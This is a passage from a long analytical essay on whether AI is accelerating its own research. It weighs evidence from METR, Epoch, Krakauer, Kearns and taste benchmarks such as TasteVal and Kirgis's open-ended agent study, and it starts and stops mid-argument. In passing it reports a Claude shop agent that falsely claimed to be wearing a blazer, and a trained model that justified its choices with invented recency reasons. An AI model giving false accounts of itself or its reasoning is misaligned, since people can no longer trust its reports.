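Until recently, Anthropic's position supported the sceptics. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, and in September the company had found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

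These statements fit METR's figures better than they first appear to. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, on the simplest reading AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. That is just short of the threshold, and well within the margin of error on either side. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

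The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, gains on benchmarks have not carried over to the work OpenAI's researchers need done. METR's study doesn't settle whether he is right, because it covered only Anthropic and relied heavily on benchmarks.

A paper led by the economist Tom Cunningham makes a different objection, that the feedback loops from better AI to faster AI research are too weak to sustain themselves. This could be true even if the pace had really doubled, because better tools could speed up research once without making each later improvement arrive sooner than the last.

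Some people who took the possibility of an explosion seriously had also expected a smaller speed-up by now. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's best estimate is well above that range, though its lower figure of 1.3 is at the top of it.

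### Why better data may not settle it

Participants in CSET's July 2025 workshop broadly held one of two views. Some expected automation to build on itself until AI far surpassed humans, while others expected progress to level off with people still needed for some of the work. CSET describes two ways people could remain necessary. Under Amdahl's law, AI might take over coding and experiments, but progress would be limited by the tasks it cannot do. In an "expanding pie", automating one task would reveal new ones that only people can do.

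At Anthropic, checking AI-written code now holds up programmers, and Wilmers and colleagues found employees taking on "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of their agents. But in CSET's report, those who expect rapid progress reply that a bottleneck may last only until somebody builds better tools, and that faster research would bring those tools sooner. Code review could also become a task for AI.

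The same difficulty applies to METR's finding that no significant bottleneck seems likely to stop progress in the next twelve months. CSET had warned that researchers who see no bottleneck cannot easily tell whether none exists or one exists but has not begun to matter. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and METR said it was not confident in its assessment.

The pace could also fall for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Slower growth in benchmark scores in early 2027 would therefore not be enough to show that automation has stalled.

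### Which rungs are done?

Coding is the part of AI research closest to being fully automated. At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code, but people still review it and decide what much of it is for.

Running experiments is partly automated. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and OpenAI's system can carry out well-defined projects. But people often have to step in, and Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance and little from fully autonomous work.

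Choosing experiments is at best partly automated. The alignment project shows that agents can find better methods than human researchers when they have a score to guide them. McCandlish, summarising METR's conclusions, said that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. When Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unpublished research questions, the agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected their results.

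CSET puts one more rung above these, strategy and leadership, which means setting directions and deciding which projects get resources. AI has not taken over this work at either company. In January 2026, CSET knew of no benchmark for this rung or for coming up with research ideas, and warned that there might be little data on progress at the top until shortly before full automation.

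## Do AI abilities rise together or separately?

Premise 3 of the lag argument, that good judgment does not come quickly along with research skill, would be doubtful if a single general ability lay behind everything an AI system does. Raising that ability by training a model on code would then improve the model's policy advice too. Psychologists have debated a similar idea about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that one "general intelligence" explained it. A single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores on mental tests, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Several researchers have now run the same kind of analysis on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

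### Finding one ability in a table of scores

The usual method is principal component analysis. Suppose we give a hundred models a maths test and a coding test, and plot each model's coding score against its maths score. If the models that are good at maths are also good at coding, the points form a long, thin cloud along a diagonal. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is its score on the first component, which here measures how good it is at the two tests overall. The second component runs at right angles to the first and measures how much better a model is at coding than at maths.

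With forty tests, the cloud has forty dimensions, but the method is the same. Each component is a weighted sum of the test scores, and researchers report how much of the variance, a standard measure of spread, it captures. If the first component captures 90 per cent, one number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the table.

Epoch AI gathered scores on 39 benchmarks and applied this method to those created in 2023 or later. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component, which Epoch calls "general capability", captured about half the variance, and that all the benchmarks had positive weights on it. The weights were fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.29 for the coding test Aider Polyglot, down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Most models had not taken most of the tests, so Epoch filled each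 gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

The second component was much smaller, and only just larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer, at office tasks in a simulated software company, and at the factory-building game Factorio, but weak at understanding video, visual physics puzzles and very hard maths. The Epoch researcher who found this mixture could not name it until a colleague recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

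Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce the same large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that do everything. Premise 3 would be much weaker in the deep world. In the contingent world, judgment would improve only if somebody worked on it directly, and developers have much poorer training signals for judgment than for code.

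Both worlds have precedents. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch sees Claudiness as evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. The evidence is weak, as Epoch says, because the component barely stands out from noise.

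### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Correlations between pairs of benchmarks also suggest a common factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the same models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as maths and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore tends to predict its rank in another category almost as well as its rank within the same category.

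These results led Epoch to combine the benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D. The expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a sets how steeply the score rises with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 should score 27, 50 and 73 per cent respectively.

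Epoch estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit all known results. This lets it compare an old model with a new one that took none of the same tests, as long as other models took some tests from each set. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

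Epoch built its index on the assumption that there is only one general ability, so the index cannot show that this is true. A highly specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field. Epoch also publishes separate versions for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the same model can score 160 on maths and 155 overall.

Even if AI abilities share a general factor, they need not arrive at the same time. Suppose a benchmark of AI engineering has a difficulty of 150 and a benchmark of policy advice has a difficulty of 180, both with a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 would score 50 per cent on engineering and 5 per cent on advice. If capability rose by 15 points a year, advice would reach 50 per cent two years after engineering. If automated research doubled that pace once engineering reached 50 per cent, the lag would be one year. A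 general factor would therefore shorten the lag without necessarily removing it, and how long it lasts would depend on how much harder good advice is than AI research.

### Why correlations mislead

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone can produce high correlations between abilities. Suppose coding and policy advice have nothing in common except that developers improve both every year. On each test, differences in release date spread the models' scores with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 20 points. Individual differences between models, unrelated from one test to the other, add a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the two sets of scores would then be about 0.8.

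We square the two sources of spread and add them, which gives a total variance of 400 + 100 = 500 on each test. The tests share only the 400 from the release date, so their correlation is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. Principal component analysis would find one component with 90 per cent of the variance. But among models released on the same day, the correlation would be zero, and extra training on code would not improve a model's advice. Similarly, among children aged four to fourteen, taller children tend to know more words because they are older.

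Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 is lower than the one in this example, in which there is no general ability. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a long period will correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the reading test Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so it is more likely to correlate weakly with other tests.

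One remedy is to subtract the effect of the date, but this can remove too much. If a single general ability had grown steadily each year, it would be so closely tied to the date that subtracting the date would remove most of the ability too. The uncorrected figure probably overstates how much the abilities share, and the corrected figure may understate it.

### Taking out the date

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. The analysis centred on five of these, which covered general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, short coding problems and hard science questions. Only 19 models had complete results on all five. The first component captured 90 per cent of the variance.

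Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The date explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance on each benchmark. Two benchmarks that shared only a date effect of about 60 per cent each would correlate at about 0.6, but Krakauer's average correlation was 0.82. Removing the time trend lowered that average only to 0.71, and the first component still captured 77 per cent of the variance. No second component was statistically significant.

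Abilities seem to rise together more than the passage of time would explain, at least on these five tests. But a straight line is a crude correction for time. Progress sped up in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, and a speed-up pushes newer models above the line on every benchmark. Krakauer partly avoids this problem by looking at models released closer together. The first component captured 92 per cent of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven from April to September 2024.

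Krakauer reads this fall as a sign that developers have begun to specialise. Among models released after September 2024 the figure was 64 per cent on a slightly different set of tests, but only four models had the necessary scores. That is too few for a statistical test, and adding a few more could reverse the result. The decline would fit the idea that predicting text teaches many skills at once while later training teaches particular ones.

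Krakauer also removed the general component. Competition maths and hard science were still positively correlated, as were school maths and coding, but most other pairs were negatively correlated. Krakauer's conclusion that these negative correlations show gains in one skill coming at the expense of another is not safe. When five benchmarks carry almost equal weight in the general component, removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero. This pushes their average correlation towards −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

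### Do benchmarks measure what they claim?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, uses a far larger sample of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The tests were 19 groups of multiple-choice puzzles, ranging from counting objects to spotting sarcasm. Larger models generally do better at everything, so size, like date, can create a spurious general factor. Kearns therefore corrected for size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), where Krakauer corrected for date. The correction lowered the average rank correlation between puzzle groups from 0.64 to 0.48.

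A standard analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tests had in common. Kearns's own model, which takes size into account, found three substantial factors, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size. The thesis's comparisons undermine this, because almost the same three factors appeared when Kearns left size out but transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits at 0 and 100 per cent. The number of abilities an analysis finds therefore depends partly on the scale used for the scores. Kearns's model also predicted scores on unseen puzzle groups slightly better than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

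The number of factors is disputed, but the abilities in all three improve as models get larger, each starting at a different size. The first factor covers simple tasks such as counting and reading dates, and rises in fairly small models. The second covers logical deduction and tasks that need some feel for people, such as recognising sarcasm or judging what caused an event, and begins to rise in larger models. The third covers keeping track of many steps, and appears mostly in the largest. Coding and strategic judgment might likewise both improve with size, but at different points.

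A study led by the University of Cambridge, published in *Nature* in April 2026, used a method called ADeLe to rate tasks on 18 scales, such as how much attention or reasoning a task demands and how unusual it is. The method builds an ability profile from a model's results on many rated tasks, then uses the profile to predict whether the model will succeed at a task it has not seen before. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that current benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to, and often test other abilities instead.

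This makes the correlations harder to interpret. If a benchmark meant to test reasoning mostly tests scientific knowledge, its correlation with a science exam shows only that both test knowledge. The study also found that models' strengths differ with their size, family and method of reasoning, and a single general score would hide these differences. In principle, researchers could rate the licence decision on the same 18 scales and use a model's profile to predict how well it would advise, but they could check the prediction only if somebody could mark the advice as right or wrong.

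### Putting people on the scale

All these comparisons are between models, but the lag argument is about when AI advice will match that of the best human advisers. Even if a single scale captured the differences between models, their pattern of strengths could still be very different from people's. Researchers who added people to Epoch's index found that most people solve visual puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly.

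The researchers therefore scored every model and every group of people separately on four abilities: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and old-fashioned question answering. At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on science, including committees of experts. They had roughly caught up with skilled generalists on long practical tasks, and had probably passed the average person but not the experts on abstract puzzles. Nobody had given the newest models the old question-answering tests.

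The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale, but only about 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently. The gaps between the abilities are large enough to take seriously, but the dates when models pass each human group are much less certain.

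### The jagged frontier

Jaggedness, the rival to the idea of one general ability, is the tendency of AI to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look similar. The term comes from a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues on how AI affected knowledge workers' productivity. They found that how difficult a task seemed to people had little to do with whether AI could do it, as *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

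Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring a model's jaggedness by how widely its scores vary across tasks, with each score expressed in standard deviations above or below the human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average for human experts on a maths competition and 1.02 below the average for ordinary people on visual puzzles, which gives a jaggedness of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the same averages, and its jaggedness fell to 0.91.

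Morris and colleagues take the fall as a sign that Gemini's abilities are becoming more even, though they call the example simplified because it uses only two tasks. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 out of 15 in the maths competition, so its score could barely rise further even if its maths improved a lot. Still, its puzzle score went from well below average to above average in one generation, so a striking weakness need not last. Morris and colleagues also suggest that training with verifiable rewards may make models more jagged, while more or different text in the earlier stage of training may make them less so. If they are right, the methods that are automating AI research would also widen the lead that AI's research skills have over its other skills.

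In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, first given as a talk in October 2025, Helen Toner of CSET argues that AI abilities will probably remain uneven. She gives four reasons. Some tasks are easier to verify than others. The context for some tasks, such as a code base, fits into the model's input, while other tasks depend on out-of-date documents and knowing which colleague to phone. Some settings are cooperative, but in others opponents try to trick the system. Finally, some work is physical or goes better in person.

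AI research is on the easy side of all four of Toner's distinctions, while the licence decision is on the hard side of at least three. Nobody can quickly check the advice, much of what matters is known to officials but never written down, and the company that wants the licence has a strong incentive to influence the adviser. If Toner is right, we should expect a gap between the two abilities even if models keep improving at both. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but asks readers to pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive. Toner also acknowledges the main objection, that automated AI research could fix whatever AI is still bad at.

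Some of Toner's evidence is about older models, such as a Claude model that ran a small shop at Anthropic, sold metal cubes at a loss and claimed to be wearing a blazer. These failures show that AI abilities were uneven then, but the argument that they will stay uneven depends on the four reasons.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many goals and environments and no principled way to decide how much each should count, so any overall score depends on somebody's choice of weights. AI systems also work very differently from human brains, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, a combination they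 call "strange intelligence".

Their argument is compatible with the statistics. They say that reducing intelligence to one number loses a lot of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated, and the correlations on the benchmarks in these studies are strong. Their more useful point is that an AI's strong performance on one kind of test does not justify confidence about its performance on another. A high IQ score may indicate a person's other abilities because researchers have studied how those abilities go together in humans, but nobody has established the same for AI. Equally, a bizarre mistake does not prove that an AI system lacks ability in general.

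This matters most for when AI strategic judgment can be trusted. A minister who reads a clear, well-informed memo from a human adviser can reasonably assume that the adviser won't make a basic mistake on the next page, because in people these abilities usually go together. The minister can't assume this about an AI, even if its advice is excellent, so the AI would have to prove itself separately on each kind of question.

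### The missing tests

The benchmarks that Epoch lists as carrying most of the weight in its two components cover science, maths, coding, video, puzzles, games and computer use. None of them requires a model to advise on a large, uncertain decision that is hard to reverse. The simulated software company comes nearest to policy analysis, but the model is given its task and a checker can mark the result. Krakauer's five main tests are even less like policy analysis. Among Kearns's puzzles, the closest to judgment about values are questions about what a typical person would say caused an event, and these have an answer key.

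Epoch's index is unlikely to include tests of strategic judgment. Epoch only accepts benchmarks that give scores between 0 and 1, which excludes those that rank models by head-to-head contests. But having experts choose the better of two memos is one of the few practical ways to score policy advice. The correlations between individual benchmarks and the index also vary widely around the median, from 0.46 to 0.96, even though the index is built from those benchmarks. A test of strategic judgment could fall anywhere in that range, or below it.

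Epoch suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that models have not seen in training, follow the general component. To do this for strategic judgment, researchers would need to compare models released at about the same time, because otherwise release date alone would again produce a correlation. They would also need an independent way to tell good advice from bad. Forecasting comes closest to meeting these conditions, and benchmarks such as ForecastBench already score models on it.

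## Does automating research require judgment that carries over to other fields?

People still make most decisions about which AI experiments to run, so premise 2 depends on whether those decisions require the same judgment as advising on the licence or something narrower.

### Why faster coding isn't enough

The most detailed model of this work is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments. It calculates a company's research effort by multiplying the amount of experimental work the company completes by its research taste.

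Faster coding soon leads to a shortage of computing power. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week and its programmers can write 50. AI coders that wrote 500 a week would only double the number of experiments run, because the chips couldn't run the other 400. The simulation's limit is less strict, since extra coding labour can partly make up for scarce chips, but nobody knows by how much. The modellers' 90 per cent range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. Better taste eases the shortage, because a well-chosen experiment yields more information for the same computing time.

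### A scale for taste

The simulation places researchers on a bell curve and gives the median researcher a taste of 1. Someone about three standard deviations above the median, roughly the best in a thousand, has a taste of 3.7, which means they learn 3.7 times as much from the same experiments as the median researcher. The simulation rates AI systems on the same scale, where they can surpass the best humans. Each further three standard deviations multiplies taste by 3.7, so an AI six standard deviations above the median would have a taste of about 14, and one nine above would have about 50.

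An AI's research taste improves by a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute doubles. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Better taste leads to more efficient software, which makes better AI with better taste. In a taste-only singularity, this loop accelerates without more chips or better coding, so each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last.

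With the AI Futures Project's median values, each doubling of research taste takes longer than the one before. Effective compute has to grow about 16-fold before taste doubles. By then ideas are harder to find, and each further gain takes about 2.4 times as much research effort. Since taste has only doubled, the next doubling takes 1.2 times as long. But small changes in the values can reverse this result, as in Eth and Davidson's toy model, and in 38 per cent of the simulations each doubling is faster than the one before.

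The AI Futures Project says that only some of its values rest on data, and calls the others "intuitive guesses". The 3.7 is an assumption about people. Survey answers from twelve respondents roughly support the shape of the curve within the human range, but nobody knows whether an AI nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas fifty times better. The modellers had no direct measurement of how fast AI taste improves, so they estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other tasks. The lag argument also depends on how the simulation converts research ability into ability at everything else, and the AI Futures Project calls that conversion very rough.

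### Three accounts of taste

Research taste might be general judgment under uncertainty. A researcher deciding whether to abandon a line of work has a limited budget, noisy results and a favourite theory, and a minister deciding on the licence has much the same problems. If taste is general in this way, AI would develop good strategic judgment at about the time research was fully automated, and only the evidence needed to trust that judgment would come later.

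Taste might also be a narrow skill, learned by watching thousands of experiments that each finish in hours or days. An AI could learn that a certain change to the training data rarely helps, yet learn nothing about how a foreign government will react to a refused licence. Its taste might even go out of date within AI research as methods change. If taste is this narrow, AI research could be fully automated while AI advice stayed poor, and the lag argument would be as strong as before.

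Or AI might need little research taste, because it could try every idea and keep whatever worked. AI could then automate research sooner, with even less judgment that carries over to other fields. But this only works if small experiments predict the results of large training runs.

### Learning to pick the winner

One way to test the narrow account is to train a model only on which research ideas succeeded. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, did this using public leaderboards for language-processing methods. They had a strong model describe each method without its name or results, and made 11,488 pairs of ideas with known winners. The model under test reads a research goal and two ideas, and predicts which idea scored higher. It must be right with the ideas shown in both orders, so random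 guessing would score 25 per cent.

Two small models scored between 20 and 30 per cent before training. Training raised the better one to 77.1 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 61.1 per cent with no special training. Versions trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, with a reward for naming the right winner, scored about 71 to 73 per cent. So developers can train at least this part of taste with a verifiable reward, much as they train coding.

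The skill carried over only partly to new topics. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, most of the trained versions scored 41 to 49 per cent. These pairs were probably harder, since Mule and colleagues did not sort them by how far apart the two scores were, and GPT-5's score also fell, to 46 per cent. But the best trained version's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 16 points to 3, which suggests that much of what training added was knowledge of one field. The results were better on another team's pairs, where the best version scored 67.5 per cent against 51.4 for GPT-4.1, an older model that could also look up related papers.

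The version that transferred best gave some of the worst reasons. Its explanations got shorter during training, until it often justified a choice by saying the idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A company that only wants to shortlist experiments might accept this, but a minister would not. The test also covers only a small part of taste, because every idea had already led to a published result and someone else had chosen the problem.

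AI judges do less well at matching experts' opinions of an idea. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares their scores with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' on any dimension. Experts disagree with one another, though, so even a perfect judge's correlation would be well below 1.

### Beating experts at a fixed problem

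*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures taste separately from coding. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI coder, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each of the eight tasks, which include selecting training data and fine-tuning a model, has a score to improve and a limit of 40 hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts used the same coder under the same limits, at least two to a task, and the best attempt on each task set the standard. If the expert with the best attempt needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's taste is rated 2.

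Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert. The leading models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also replaced the guess in the AI Futures Project's simulation with their measured rate. Under the values Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was using in August 2026, 51 per cent of simulations had a taste-only singularity. The measured rate raised this to 88 per cent. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that the parts of taste they did not measure, such as choosing problems worth solving, improve just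 as fast.

The parts they left out could matter a lot. In a second calculation, based on the economic model from Tom Cunningham's team, progress sustains itself over most of the plausible range if AI directs all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all when experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. A company that needed people to choose its research problems might therefore never get an intelligence explosion.

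The AI beat the human experts, but Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions in its work. They had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, and it found no component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions counted as inventions either. About 72 per cent combined published methods, 20 per cent followed a standard recipe and 8 per cent changed an existing method. Much of experts' work on a well-defined problem is recombining existing methods, and AI can now do this without anything resembling strategic judgment.

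The models were weaker at judging evidence. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's taste fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the score. Still, the drop is consistent with the Anthropic alignment project, where agents beat people when they had a number to maximise.

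### When the question is open

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no score. The tasks were the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

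The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began well, with ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial data. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other tried a few methods without success, concluded that nothing of the kind could work, and wrote a paper saying so. Its reviewer called the inference "highly non-scientific".

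AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. Both agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting over, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

An AI reviewer that could reliably spot bad research might be used to train AI to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers the reviewing tool assessed were bad, so they could not tell whether it could distinguish good papers from bad or would have rejected anything.

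A policy adviser also has to decide when the evidence is sufficient, give up on a failing plan and use a limited budget well. The experiment is therefore the best support for the view that research needs general judgment, but it doesn't prove that view, because the agents' faults could have narrower causes. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became locked into early conclusions.

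The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the organisers say they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The organisers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, except that this agent used up its model budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Developers have released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress in AI depends on open questions and how much comes from improving a known score.

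### Knowing when the instrument is wrong

Some newer models are better at one of these skills, recognising when a result can't be trusted. Clark, in *Import AI 482*, describes SciResearch-Eval, a benchmark from the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. An agent must estimate the thermal properties of an unknown material, such as how well it conducts heat. It gets the results of one heating experiment, designs four more, and fits a computer simulation to the measurements. For each property it must report a range that has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value, and the scoring rewards ranges that accurately reflect the uncertainty.

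The task is hard because the simulator may be wrong, for example by ignoring heat that escapes through the sides of the sample, and the agent isn't told. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models succeeded only at their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight models never succeeded. The successful agents tried to measure where the simulator was accurate and based their estimates on that.

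Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes this as a sign that the most powerful models are getting better at generalising. The result favours the general account, because the skill appeared in the strongest all-round models and in a field far from AI research. But each material has an exact answer, so developers could also train the skill directly. A minister's briefing may also leave something out, such as a rival government's plans, but there may be no experiment to reveal the gap.

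### Can more experiments replace taste?

If AI could make up for poor taste by running more experiments, its weaknesses in judgment would matter less for automation. In the previous issue of his newsletter, Clark described FrontierML, a benchmark in which agents spend money on computing and data to improve performance on 21 machine-learning tasks. A human researcher gained 56 points on average with $10 per task and 66.1 with $200. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, gained 45.4 and 58.8 with the same budgets, so it needed twenty times as much money to slightly beat the human's $10 result. A company can easily afford to spend twenty times as much on a $10 task, but not on a large training run.

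Jaffe and Sherburn's results also count against this account, although they were testing something else. They let Claude Opus 4.8 write its own code on the same tasks, with the same limit on computing time. It carried out about three times as many training runs as it did with the separate coder, but its taste score was nearly the same (0.80, compared with 0.84 with the coder). It also checked its score about half as often, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, small tests may even have done harm, because the agents used them to reject ideas that a proper test might have supported.

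With chips in short supply, extra experiments look like an inefficient substitute for taste. They help most on problems where each attempt takes little compute and the score is reliable, and on those problems the best models already have better taste than the experts they were compared with.

### The missing transfer test

The evidence suggests that research taste is a mixture of narrow skill and broader judgment. Designing experiments to improve a known score seems to be a fairly narrow skill that AI is learning quickly. Choosing problems, and deciding what the evidence shows when there is no score, looks more like the judgment a strategic adviser needs, and AI is much worse at it. If AI companies can make most of their progress by improving known scores, they could automate nearly all of their research without building a good adviser. If their progress depends on open questions, AI should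 start giving good strategic advice closer to the time when research is automated.

None of these studies tested whether training in research taste also improves forecasting or policy reasoning. Mule and colleagues measured transfer only from one set of research benchmarks to another. A fairly simple direct test would be to train one copy of a model to pick winning research ideas, give a second copy the same amount of training on something unrelated, and compare the two on forecasting questions and policy cases. Researchers would need the second copy because some of the improvement might come from learning to answer consistently. Mule and colleagues' models became much less likely to change their answer when the two ideas they were comparing swapped places, which would help on many tests without being judgment.

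If the copy trained on research ideas forecast better, full research automation would be more likely to produce good advice too. If it did not, that would be weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion, because a larger model might generalise where a small one failed.

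## Can AI forecasters be trained on questions that have already resolved?

Forecasting is the part of strategic judgment that is easiest to check. If developers can train it much as they train coding, good judgment may arrive soon after research skill, which would make premise 3 of the lag argument less plausible. Since 2025, several groups have tried training models on questions that have already resolved but whose outcomes the models don't know.

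### One old question, step by step

A language model's training text contains almost no information about events after a date called its knowledge cutoff, so a developer can ask the model to forecast later events whose outcomes are already known. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question dated 12 December 2023, which asks whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft into Earth orbit and return it by June 2024. The answer isn't in the training text of a model with a November 2023 cutoff. The developer gives the model news published up to 12 December and asks for a probability. The question resolved yes in March 2024, so the developer can score the forecast immediately.

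Forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, so the reward is minus the score. Suppose the model makes four attempts at forecasting an event that happened, and answers 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.235. As with code, training then strengthens the attempts that beat the average, here the 0.6 and the 0.8.

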